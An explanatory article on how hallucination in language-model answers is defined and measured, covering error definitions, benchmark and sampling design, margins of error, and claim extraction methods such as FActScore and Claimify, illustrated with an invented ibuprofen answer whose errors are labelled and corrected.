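# Measuring hallucination in open-ended generation: expert fact-checking, error typology and confidence calibration

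## What counts as a hallucination in a long answer

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce fluent text whether or not the facts in it are right. Researchers call a statement a hallucination if it reads as fact but is false or unsupported. Two groups can report very different hallucination rates for the same text because they disagree on what to count.

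Take an invented answer to someone who has asked about ibuprofen, a common painkiller:

> Ibuprofen came out of research at Boots, the British chemist, in the 1960s. Adults who buy it without a prescription should take no more than 1,400 mg a day. A 2018 trial in Bergen found that taking it with food halves the risk of stomach bleeding. I'm not certain, but it is probably fine to take alongside lithium.

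The answer is the whole text, and a claim is one statement in it that a checker can test on its own. There are roughly four claims here. Boots did develop ibuprofen in the 1960s. The dose is slightly off, since over-the-counter packs in Britain and the United States give a limit of 1,200 mg. The Bergen trial is fabricated. The guess about lithium is also wrong, and dangerously so, because ibuprofen can raise the level of lithium in the blood, but it comes with an open admission of doubt. The answer therefore contains between one and four hallucinations, depending on the definition.

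### Against the world, or against a source

Factuality means that a claim agrees with the world, as shown by outside evidence. The dose, the trial and the lithium guess all fail that test. Faithfulness means that a claim agrees with a particular document that the model received or cites. If the assistant had received a pharmacy leaflet that gave the 1,200 mg limit but didn't mention Boots, Bergen or lithium, all four claims would be unfaithful, including the true one.

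In *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) trace the term "hallucination" to 2017 work on turning tables of data into prose, and then to 2020 research on summarization. In both tasks, the output is supposed to be faithful to a source. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) took 500 BBC articles and collected one-sentence summaries of each from four systems and from BBC journalists. Trained annotators then marked every passage in the summaries that the article did not support. More than 70% of the summaries contained at least one such passage.

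Maynez and colleagues sorted the hallucinations they found in generated summaries into two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material in the source, as when a system called Sadiq Khan, a candidate for mayor of London, a "former London mayor". An extrinsic hallucination adds something the source does not contain. For example, one system correctly dated the election to 2016, although the article never gave the year. Maynez and colleagues would accept such additions if they were true and improved the summary, but over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong.

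Two years later, *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gave this division the form that most later papers cite. Intrinsic output contradicts the source. For example, if an article gives 2019 as the year the first Ebola vaccine was approved and a summary of it gives 2021, the error is intrinsic. Extrinsic output is what the source can neither confirm nor refute. Judged against the leaflet, the 1,400 mg limit is an intrinsic error and the other three claims are extrinsic.

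Researchers have since used "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" in different senses. Someone who asks an assistant an open question usually supplies no document, so researchers had to choose something else to serve as the source, and they chose differently. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) classes "Charles Dickens" as an intrinsic hallucination when the question is who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, because it contradicts the ground truth. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses "extrinsic" for statements that are false about the real world, which would make the Dickens answer extrinsic. Anyone comparing published counts of extrinsic errors should first check which definition each study used.

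### Against what the model knows

Under a third definition, a statement is a hallucination if it conflicts with what the model knows, or at least with what it had the chance to learn, whether or not the statement is true. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, argue for a version of this. They define hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data or with the user's input, and treat factuality as a separate problem. In their example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked at the end of 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, and it describes the Tokyo Games of 2021. The answer is false, but they do not count it as a hallucination because it is consistent with the training data. A true answer can also be a hallucination. If a document places the 2024 Games on Mars and the user asks where the Games took place according to the document, "Paris" is factually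 true but a hallucination because it contradicts the input.

The separation matters in practice because an out-of-date model needs newer information, whereas a model that makes things up needs some way to recognise when it lacks information and decline to answer. But outside auditors can rarely inspect the training data, so Bang and colleagues draw questions from Wikipedia, which they assume every major model has trained on, and also ask about things that do not exist.

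Other researchers judge what a model knows by its behaviour instead of its training data, and count a fact as known if the model reliably produces it when asked. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) put each question to a model six times and counted the answer as known only if all six attempts contained it. They then changed the surrounding prompt and asked again. Three small open models got between 4% and 24% of these known questions wrong, depending on the prompt, and some of the errors appeared even when the added text only told the model to be factual and precise. More recent models have the same weakness. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested a Claude model on questions about scientists that required choosing between two candidates, and reports that about 61% of its mistakes came on questions where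 it answered both of the underlying facts correctly when asked about them separately.

If the model gives 1,200 mg every time someone asks directly for the ibuprofen limit, then the 1,400 mg in its long answer conflicts with what it has learned. The model has learned nothing about the subject of the Bergen trial, so that claim creates no such conflict. Read literally, this definition therefore counts only the dose as a hallucination and misses the made-up study, which most readers would consider the clearest case.

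None of these researchers goes that far. Bang and colleagues would still count a non-existent trial as a hallucination, since nothing in the training data supports it, and Simhi and colleagues count both errors from ignorance and errors made despite knowledge. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) also counts both, using "semantic illusion" when some rewording of the question brings out the right answer and "confabulation" when none does. The distinction is probably more useful for diagnosing an error than for deciding whether to count it.

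### Errors that come with a doubt

HalluScoring 2026 was a competition in which 13 teams built systems to detect hallucinations in Arabic answers. In the competition's HalluScore dataset, annotators marked an unsupported claim as a hallucination if the model presented it as fact (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026, *Halluscoring 2026*). If the model hesitated or admitted ignorance when giving a wrong answer, they marked it as an error but not a hallucination. A plain factuality count includes both.

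The full rules appear in Alansari and Luqman (2026), in *HalluScore*. "I don't know" is not a hallucination, and neither is a cautious answer. An answer containing "many people believe" is one, presumably because the phrase reports other people's opinion and conveys no doubt about it. (Taken at its word, such a sentence may even be true.)

Applied to the ibuprofen answer, with the leaflet as source, the conventions give four different totals:

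| What the checker counts | Boots | Dose | Bergen trial | Lithium | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims the leaflet does not support | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| False or invented claims | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| False or invented claims stated without doubt | no | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| Claims at odds with what the model knows | no | yes | no | no | 1 |

These differences persist in larger samples. If an audit of a medicines assistant checked 200 answers of ten claims each and found 100 of the 2,000 claims wrong, the error rate would be 5%. If 30 of the wrong claims were explicitly marked as uncertain, only the other 70 would count as hallucinations under the HalluScore rule, giving a rate of 3.5%.

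In HalluTruthQA, HalluScoring's other dataset, annotators labelled a whole answer as hallucinated if it contained at least one false or unsupported claim, even if the main point was right and only a date or citation was wrong. HalluScore's annotators labelled that kind of answer "no hallucination" but recorded the faulty passage. Under the HalluTruthQA rule, the hallucination rate in the imaginary audit could be anywhere from 5% (if ten answers contained all the errors) to 50% (if a hundred answers contained one error each).

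The teams trained their detectors on a mixture of the two datasets, but the final test used only HalluScore. The winning system on unseen questions scored 94 out of 100 in development and 77 in the test for ranking hallucinated answers above sound ones. Alansari and colleagues attribute the drop to harder questions, but the change of labelling rule may also have contributed. The conflict between the labelling rules would not have shown up in annotator agreement, which was close to perfect within each dataset.

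Yona and colleagues think hedged errors should not count as hallucinations, and describe a hedged error as "a hypothesis offered for consideration". A hedge gives the reader a cue to check the claim, which a confident error does not. Norman and colleagues likewise restrict the term to statements without qualifying language, but they include any such statement that an expert cannot verify. Under these definitions, an assistant could bring its hallucination rate to zero by putting "probably" in every sentence. Yona and colleagues concede that uniform hedging carries no information, and ask for hedges that track the model's actual uncertainty about each answer. Even then, someone who takes lithium may well act on "probably fine" without checking it.

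Exempting errors that express doubt also makes the hallucination count depend on the test's instructions. Kim and colleagues put reworded questions to two small open models under several instructions. When every instruction asked only for an answer, 2% of the questions the models had got wrong were classed as expressed doubt. Adding one instruction that invited the models to admit uncertainty raised the share to 32%, and those cases no longer counted as hallucinations, although the models were the same. Researchers do not consistently separate hallucination from uncertainty. Of 91 papers that Kim and colleagues audited, 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should keep the two apart, and four had done so in their own work. An auditor can avoid most of the dispute by publishing both the total number of wrong claims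 and the number that carried no hedge.

Whether hedges deserve credit depends on calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. An assistant is well calibrated if about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true, and about half of those it makes with 50% confidence. Good calibration is not enough to identify which claims are wrong. Yona and colleagues point out that a model would be perfectly calibrated if it attached 60% confidence to every answer and was right 60% of the time.

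A model abstains when it declines to answer or says it does not know. Abstaining prevents errors but also withholds some answers that would have been right. On *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B had the same rate of sound descriptions, 38.8%, but Llama's hallucination rate was 30% and Gemma's was 59%, because Llama abstained more often.

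The hallucination rate also depends on how abstentions are counted. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 25 wrong, and declines 15. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) divides wrong answers by all questions, which gives a rate of 25%. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) divides them by the questions the model did not get right, including abstentions, which gives 62.5%. A published rate should therefore state its denominator, along with the three things *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) requires before anything is called a hallucination: what counts as true, which part of it the model could see, and what happens when sources conflict.

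### Why free text is harder to score

Most of the figures above come from questions with short answers, which a checker can compare with an answer key. For a question about when the schistosomiasis worm was discovered, the checker only has to see whether the model answered 1851. HalluScore also prompted the models to answer briefly and leave out details, so, unsurprisingly, its annotators rarely found a correct answer with false details attached.

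An open question about ibuprofen has no answer key. The model chooses what to mention, and the checker has to look for evidence on each point. Some of that evidence is obscure, and some, as with the Bergen trial, does not exist. One answer may contain ten claims or fifty, with true and false ones in the same sentence, so a single label of right or wrong loses most of the information. The claims also differ in importance. An error about when Boots did its research would harm nobody, while the error about lithium could put someone in hospital, but each counts as one wrong claim out of four.

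The answer also leaves out important information. The ibuprofen text contains no warning for people with stomach ulcers or for women late in pregnancy. Even if a checker corrected all three faulty claims, the answer could still be unsafe. A count of false claims would not include these omissions, because an omission is not a claim.

Researchers have made the most progress on the first of these difficulties, the mixed answer. In 2023 they began to score long answers claim by claim, so an answer that is 90% correct can score 90%. The best-known example is FActScore, a method Sewon Min and colleagues published that year. Someone still has to judge how much the errors matter and notice what the answer leaves out.

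## Choosing which questions to ask and how many answers to check

A hallucination rate applies only to the set of questions used to measure it. On LongFact, a set of questions about well-documented topics, OpenAI's GPT-5 models can have hallucination rates of about 1% without searching the web. On HalluHard, a harder set from February 2026, models from the same family have rates between 65% and 85%. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives both figures. Part of the gap arises because HalluHard also counts a true claim as a hallucination if the source that the model cites does not support it. Much of the rest comes from the choice of questions.

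### Where the questions come from

To measure how often a medicines assistant misleads its users, an evaluator would ideally draw answers at random from its ordinary traffic. Every conversation then has the same chance of selection, so the rate in the sample estimates the rate that users meet. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes a version of this method. OpenAI drew past ChatGPT conversations uniformly at random, removed the last answer from each, had the new model write a replacement, and automatically labelled the replacements for banned content such as harassment. It did not label them for factual errors, although it has measured those on production traffic for GPT-5. To check the method, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself, and the simulated rates were typically within a factor of 1.2 of the real ones.

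Even that sample left out conversations that included images and those from users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Outside auditors usually cannot see the traffic. Ordinary traffic also contains few of the questions that matter most. If one in 200 questions about medicines is about lithium, more than a third of random samples of 200 such questions will contain none about lithium.

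To measure factual errors in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI used conversations that users of its earlier models had flagged as wrong. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports whether the new answer contains any factual error and whether it repeats the error that the user reported. An auditor needs both measures, since an assistant could correct an ibuprofen dose that a user complained about and invent a trial in the next sentence. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the reported ones. OpenAI warns readers not to treat the absolute error rates on these conversations as production rates, which it expects to be much lower.

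Comparisons between models on flagged conversations can also favor the newer model. Suppose a model gets a question wrong on half its attempts and users flag only the wrong answers. Every flagged answer then contains an error, but the same model would be right about half the time if asked again. A newer model compared with the original flagged answers would therefore look better even if it were no more accurate. Having both models answer afresh doesn't fully solve the problem, because the questions were still selected from those the older model got wrong. OpenAI acknowledges a similar problem elsewhere in the Astra card, where earlier models do badly on trick prompts because the prompts were designed to defeat them.

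Users also flag only the errors they notice. Someone holding a packet of ibuprofen might spot that 1,400 mg is over the limit, but few people would look up the Bergen trial. So flagged conversations probably underrepresent convincing fabrications.

Outside auditors mostly write their own questions. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models on US elections and consulted current and former election officials about what voters ask. For each of ten states, they wrote 15 ordinary questions about topics such as registration and postal voting, and five leading questions built on false or disputed claims. Of the English answers to the ordinary questions, 29% were incomplete, outdated or wrong. Experts can ensure that a test covers rare but important questions, but they do not know how often the public asks each one, so the result is an average over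 the experts' list. The researchers also deliberately picked states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or controversies, and they caution that their figures do not estimate typical performance nationwide.

The same models did much better on the leading questions. In English, none of them affirmed a misleading claim more than 4% of the time. An auditor who asked only leading questions would have thought the chatbots fairly safe for voters, and would not have found that more than a quarter of their answers to ordinary questions contained errors or omissions.

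Questions can be based on misinformation already in circulation to test whether a model rejects it. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots correctly debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. *A benchmark for AI to build trust* (2026), from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports dozens of major errors in a similar trial. Such a count must be divided by the number of answers checked to give an error rate. The timing of the questions also matters, because a model can find a fact check once it is published. Full Fact asked its questions before and after publishing its own articles, and several models gave misinformation both times.

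### A fixed set and a hard set

Full Fact has since started a benchmark with a fixed list of questions. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff scored the answers by hand on five criteria:

- factuality, meaning whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly
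- transparency about sources, uncertainty and limitations
- timeliness, including whether the chatbot recognises that its information may be stale
- consistency from day to day and between wordings
- civic responsibility, which covers balance and not amplifying misinformation

Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions. But some presented old policies or figures as current, and several gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Asking the same questions every day also revealed a handful of cases in which a chatbot was clearly inconsistent, which a single round would have missed. Daily repetition limits the benchmark to a narrow range of subjects, however, so it is better suited to tracking changes in a chatbot than to estimating how often it is wrong in general.

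Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to stay difficult even for models with web search. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the questions on research papers are about obscure papers with 5 to 30 citations. A second language model plays the user and adds two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources. A model grader then finds and reads the cited sources. A claim fails if its reference is wrong or if the source does not support what the model wrote. For programming, where models seldom cite anything, the grader looks for invented packages and functions, and fails the whole answer if it finds any.

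The best performer in the original tests, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had an average hallucination rate of 30%, against 60% without search. Search reduced the rate for GPT-5.2 with reasoning from 54% to 38%. These averages are harder to interpret than the figures for single subjects, because they combine claim error rates from three subjects with an answer error rate from programming. On research questions, search cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference from 39% to 7%, but the cited source still did not support 30% of its claims. Newer models have since replaced both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

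Multi-turn conversations also reveal errors that single questions miss. In the subjects that required citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. In programming the rate fell, apparently because users' requests became narrower as the conversation went on.

In a separate test with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models were more likely to decline questions about invented artworks and papers than questions about real but obscure ones. An auditor who asks only about things that do not exist may therefore miss the subjects on which a model is most likely to guess.

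### Settings to fix and record

The same question can produce different error rates depending on how the auditor accesses the model. Most researchers use an API, which lets a program send questions to the model, whereas most of the public uses a website or an app. There, the company adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see) and perhaps other safeguards.

In a 2024 test of election answers, Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, a majority of the expert testers judged about half of the answers inaccurate. Meta called the results "meaningless" because the testers had used APIs. Two years later, De la Fuente and colleagues queried five models through APIs, with web search on. They list the use of APIs as a limitation because consumer products may have election safeguards that the API lacks. Meta's chatbot had no comparable API, so they typed in its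 questions by hand, and they warn that its results are not directly comparable with the others.

The interface affects accuracy, though not obviously in the companies' favour. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chatbot interface, five times each. They switched off search or, with Gemini, told the model not to use it. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. Changing the API's system prompt and reasoning settings did not reliably close the gap. On this evidence, an API test is more likely to overstate a product's accuracy than to understate it, but most of the tasks had multiple-choice or numerical answers, and election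 safeguards could have the opposite effect. An auditor who wants to know what the public receives should test the product itself.

Web search and reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does before it answers, can matter even more. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46% with no reasoning and 29% at the low setting. By comparison, moving from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 without reasoning lowered the rate by only six percentage points.

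A model's name is not enough to identify the version. Companies update models silently, and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that even a named model can change over time. Auditors should record the date of every answer, and the exact version identifier where there is one.

Evaluators should record how many times they asked each question, because models give different answers on different attempts. De la Fuente and colleagues asked each question once per model and language, and describe the differences they found as indicative. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against reducing this variation by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, because that changes the behaviour under study and can even make scores vary more from question to question. He recommends averaging several attempts at each question instead. In his example, where difficulty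 is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, a second attempt cuts the variance of the overall score by a third. Doubling the number of questions would cut it by half, so new questions are usually a better use of money.

### How many answers to check

Take the audit of 200 answers with ten claims each, in which 100 of the 2,000 claims are wrong. The simplest calculation treats the claims as independent draws. The standard error, which measures how far the rate would typically stray from the truth by chance, is then

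√(0.05 × 0.95 / 2,000) = 0.0049, or about 0.5 percentage points.

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 1.0 point, so the auditor would report 5% ± 1.0.

That margin is too narrow, because claims in the same answer tend to go wrong together. If an assistant confuses two drugs with similar names, the dose, the side effects and the interactions may all be wrong. The correlation ρ measures this tendency. It is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if every answer is either entirely right or entirely wrong. With *m* claims per answer, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + ρ(*m* − 1). The survey statistician Leslie Kish called this factor the design effect, and *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, applies it to model evaluation. With ρ = 0.1 and ten claims per answer, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the margin grows by a factor of √1.9, to about 1.3 points.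 The 2,000 claims carry about as much information as 1,050 independent ones.

The value of 0.1 is an assumption and may be too low. Miller compared ordinary standard errors with ones corrected for grouping on three tests whose questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. The corrected errors were 1.1, 1.9 and 3.0 times as large. By Kish's formula, these ratios imply correlations of very roughly 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. They are a loose guide, because questions about a shared passage differ from claims in a shared answer. If ρ were 0.3, the audit's margin would be 1.8 points.

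Once the verdicts are in, the auditor does not need to guess ρ. When every answer has ten checked claims, the auditor can compute each answer's error rate, take the standard deviation of those 200 rates and divide it by √200 to get the standard error. In the example, the standard deviation would be about 9.5 points, which leads to the same 1.3-point margin.

Before the audit, the formula helps to decide between checking more answers and checking more claims in each. With a 5% error rate and ρ = 0.1:

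| Answers | Claims checked per answer | Total claims | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 1.6 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 1.3 |
| 200 | 20 | 4,000 | 1.2 |
| 400 | 5 | 2,000 | 1.1 |
| 400 | 10 | 4,000 | 0.9 |

If the cost depends mainly on the number of claims, checking five claims in each of 400 answers is better value than checking ten in each of 200. Fan and colleagues do something similar, drawing up to five claims at random from each answer. This gives short and long answers the same weight, so the result is the error rate of an average answer. It will differ from the share of all claims that are wrong if longer answers have a higher error rate.

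The margin of error for the answer error rate is wider because the sample is only 200 answers. If 10% of them contained a serious error, the margin would be about 4 percentage points.

Repeated answers to the same question add less information than answers to new questions. Full Fact's schedule would yield 1,540 answers from each chatbot over 70 days, but to only 22 questions. If a chatbot answered each question the same way every day, the 1,540 answers would reveal no more about its general accuracy than the first 22. The standard correction to the margin of error treats the answers to each question as a group. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for this correction, because with fewer the corrected margins still tend to be too small.

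Comparing two models takes a larger sample than estimating one model's rate. If each model's rate has a margin of error of 1.3 points, the margin on the difference between them is about 1.9 points when they answer different questions. Miller therefore recommends giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference on each one. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the margin on the difference falls to 1.3 points.

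Some published differences are small by this standard. GPT-5.5 answered 89% of de la Fuente and colleagues' ordinary English questions accurately and completely, and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 84%. With 150 answers from each model, the unpaired margin on that 5-point difference is nearly 8 points, so the order of the top two could easily be due to chance. Meta's model scored 61%, which is much too far below GPT-5.5 for chance to explain, although the change of interface may have contributed to the gap. In HalluHard, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate on legal questions rose from 29% at low reasoning effort to 34% at medium, then fell to 26% at high. If claims within a conversation have a correlation of 0.1, the rise from low to medium is also within the unpaired margin.

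### Checking risky questions more often

A random sample consists mostly of routine questions. If 10% of the medicines assistant's traffic is about drug interactions, 200 random answers will include about 20 on interactions, too few for a useful estimate of the error rate. In a stratified sample, the auditor divides the traffic into groups and decides how many answers to draw at random from each, for example 100 on interactions and 100 on everything else.

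Say the checkers find that 14% of the claims about interactions are wrong, and 4% of the others. The raw error rate in the sample is 9%, but it overstates the rate users meet because interactions make up half the sample and only a tenth of the traffic. Weighting each group by its share of the traffic corrects this:

0.10 × 14% + 0.90 × 4% = 5%.

With ρ = 0.1 as before, the margin on the interactions rate is 3 points, compared with 6.6 for the 20 answers about interactions in a random sample, but the margin on the overall rate rises slightly, from 1.3 points to 1.5.

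Reweighting works only if the auditor knows each group's share of the traffic and samples at random within each group. It can't be used for questions that experts invented, because they have no share of the traffic. Flagged conversations can form one group, but the auditor must then also check a random sample of unflagged conversations, which usually make up nearly all of the traffic.

### When the checkers find nothing

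Serious errors may be so rare that none appears in the sample. With an observed error rate of zero, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, as if the sample had proved that the assistant never makes serious errors. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against formulas of this kind for samples smaller than a few hundred. In its simulations with grouped questions, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave reliable intervals at every sample size.

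When checkers find no serious errors, a simple calculation gives an upper limit on the error rate. If a share *r* of all answers contained a serious error, the chance of drawing 200 answers without one would be (1 − *r*)²⁰⁰. At *r* = 1.5% that chance is just under 5%, so finding no serious errors in 200 answers rules out rates above about 1.5% with 95% confidence. This 95% limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of answers checked.

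An assistant that answers 10,000 questions a day could pass this test and still get as many as 150 of them seriously wrong. The limit also applies only to the mix of questions in the sample. If only one of 200 questions is about lithium, finding no serious errors tells an auditor almost nothing about how well the assistant answers lithium questions. The auditor would need about 3,000 answers with no serious errors to show that such errors occur in fewer than one answer in a thousand.

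## Breaking an answer into checkable claims

Claim-by-claim scoring starts with a list of short statements taken from the answer. How checkers draw up that list can double or halve the measured error rate, even when everyone agrees on the facts.

### One passage, step by step

Suppose someone asks the medicines assistant whether ibuprofen is safe in pregnancy. The answer opens with a remark about the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator, and continues:

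> It's a wonderful drug, and it went on sale without a prescription in Britain in 1983 and in the United States a year later. But since 2020 the agency has told pregnant women to avoid it from week 30, because it can damage the baby's kidneys, and your doctor will certainly suggest something else.

The auditor starts by splitting the passage wherever one part could be true and another false. This gives seven statements: the description of ibuprofen as wonderful, the two dates of sale, the FDA's advice, the danger to the kidneys, the claim that the advice was given because of the danger, and the prediction about the doctor.

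Several of these make no sense alone, so the auditor replaces "it" with ibuprofen and "the agency" with the FDA, and works out that "a year later" means 1984. The auditor also keeps the conditions in each claim. Leaving out "without a prescription" would make the true statement about 1983 false, because British doctors had prescribed ibuprofen since 1969. Similarly, a checker who reads only "ibuprofen can damage a baby's kidneys" might look for studies of babies who took the drug themselves, when the answer is about mothers who take it late in pregnancy.

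Last, the auditor drops whatever no evidence could settle. "Wonderful" is an opinion, and nobody can look up what an unnamed doctor will say. Five claims remain:

1. Ibuprofen went on sale without a prescription in Britain in 1983.
2. Ibuprofen went on sale without a prescription in the United States in 1984.
3. Since 2020, the FDA has told pregnant women to avoid ibuprofen from week 30.
4. Ibuprofen can damage an unborn baby's kidneys if the mother takes it late in pregnancy.
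5. The risk to the baby's kidneys is the reason for the FDA's 2020 advice on ibuprofen in pregnancy.

Only the third claim is wrong. The FDA's 2020 warning applies from about week 20 of pregnancy, and the 30-week limit comes from an older warning about the baby's heart. A woman in week 24 who trusted the answer might keep taking the drug.

Advice is harder to handle than opinion. "Take two tablets every four hours" is an instruction, so strictly it is neither true nor false, but it implies that the dose is safe. An auditor of medical answers should probably rewrite it as the claim that the dose is safe instead of dropping it.

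### From FActScore to Claimify

Most of the procedure comes from *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). They asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people and cut each biography into sentences. InstructGPT, a language model, then broke each sentence into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and human annotators corrected the list. A separate group of annotators checked each fact against Wikipedia. An answer's FActScore is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports, and a model's score is the average over the answers it gives. The 2023 version of ChatGPT scored 58%. Its sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported facts, so Min and colleagues judged each fact separately rather than whole sentences.

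The annotators merged InstructGPT's facts in 34% of cases, where it had divided the text too finely, and split them further in 18%. Min and colleagues nevertheless considered the uncorrected lists close enough to human ones to use in an automatic version of the score.

Biographies suit this method because nearly every sentence states a fact. Other answers are full of advice, examples and opinions. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found that FActScore turned those into claims too. FActScore also left pronouns in place, so a checker might have to verify "his" film credits without knowing whose they were. SAFE, a successor from Google DeepMind, added a step to fill in vague references and another to discard irrelevant claims. But it still extracted opinions, and the relevance step discarded some verifiable claims.

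VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which Song and colleagues define as descriptions of a single event or state, with the details, such as time and place, that a reader needs to identify it. For each sentence, the extracting model also receives the question, up to three sentences before and one after, so it can resolve references while extracting claims.

To test the extraction, three people compared VeriScore's and SAFE's lists of claims for 120 texts and chose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content. They preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. However, Song and colleagues had left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money, which probably made its lists look more cluttered. The comparison also does not measure how much of the text either list missed.

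VeriScore turned out to miss a lot. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, ran several extraction methods on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot, including Claimify, which they had developed themselves. They checked whether each claim followed from the text, then broke the sentences into individual details and checked which of those the claims covered:

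| Method | Claims that follow from the text | Verifiable details captured | Unverifiable details left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |

VeriScore rarely distorted the text, but it missed nearly half of the verifiable details. Claimify captured as many of them as SAFE did while leaving out most of the unverifiable material. GPT-4o both produced and graded the claims, so it could have overlooked its own mistakes. Metropolitansky and Larson labelled 80 claims by hand to check the first column, and disagreed with the model on five.

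Claimify first removes the unverifiable parts of each sentence, then looks for ambiguity, and then splits the sentence into claims. It puts any context it infers in square brackets, so a checker can tell it apart from what was in the answer. If it cannot resolve an ambiguity, it discards the whole sentence, even if part of it is clear.

That caution can leave errors unchecked. If the ibuprofen answer had mentioned both the FDA and the British regulator, "the agency" could have meant either, and Claimify might have discarded the second sentence, including the wrong week. Vague sentences may well contain more errors than clear ones, so an auditor should report how many the extractor dropped.

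### How much context a claim needs

Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast about electric cars on which a guest, John Smith, supports government regulations. An extractor might reduce this to "John Smith supports government regulations", which reads like a complete claim. But a checker who finds that Smith opposes healthcare regulation may mark it false, although the original sentence was true.

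They therefore judge context by its effect on the verdict. A model writes the fullest version of the claim that the text allows, then searches for evidence on both versions. If only one is supported, the shorter claim has lost important context. By this test, about 81% of Claimify's claims were satisfactory, against 78% of SAFE's and VeriScore's. Missing context can matter more than this small gap suggests. In *VeriFact* (2025), when people rewrote claims by hand to restore context, the verdict changed for 25% of them. The date can also change a verdict, so Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, fix a reference time for every claim in their benchmark.

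Adding context can also spread an error. If the fifth ibuprofen claim repeated the words "from week 30", it would be false as well, and one mistake would count twice. The error rate for the passage would rise from 20% to 40%.

### How large a claim should be

An extractor that cuts as finely as possible might find ten claims in the ibuprofen passage:

- Ibuprofen is a drug.
- People in Britain can buy it without a prescription.
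- They have been able to do so since 1983.
- People in the United States can buy it without a prescription.
- They have been able to do so since 1984.
- The FDA is an agency.
- The FDA has advised pregnant women about ibuprofen.
- It gave the advice in 2020.
- The advice is to avoid ibuprofen from week 30.
- Ibuprofen can damage a baby's kidneys.

Nine are true. The same mistake therefore gives three different error rates:

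| Unit | Number of units | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Claims with their context | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Smallest possible claims | 10 | 1 | 10% |

Splitting an answer into small claims shows exactly where an error is, but it also produces trivial claims, such as "the FDA is an agency", that increase the total count and make the error rate look lower. Checking whole sentences keeps dates and conditions with the facts they qualify, but the whole sentence counts as an error if one detail is wrong.

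Real data has the same problem. One sentence in Min and colleagues' study said that the entertainer Ylona Garcia had appeared in three named television shows. Wikipedia supported only one of the three appearances. The final list split this sentence into eight facts, including what the initials of one show stood for and that each of the three was a TV show. Four counted as supported, so the sentence scored 50%. Counting only the three appearances would have given a score of 33%, and treating the sentence as a single claim would have given zero.

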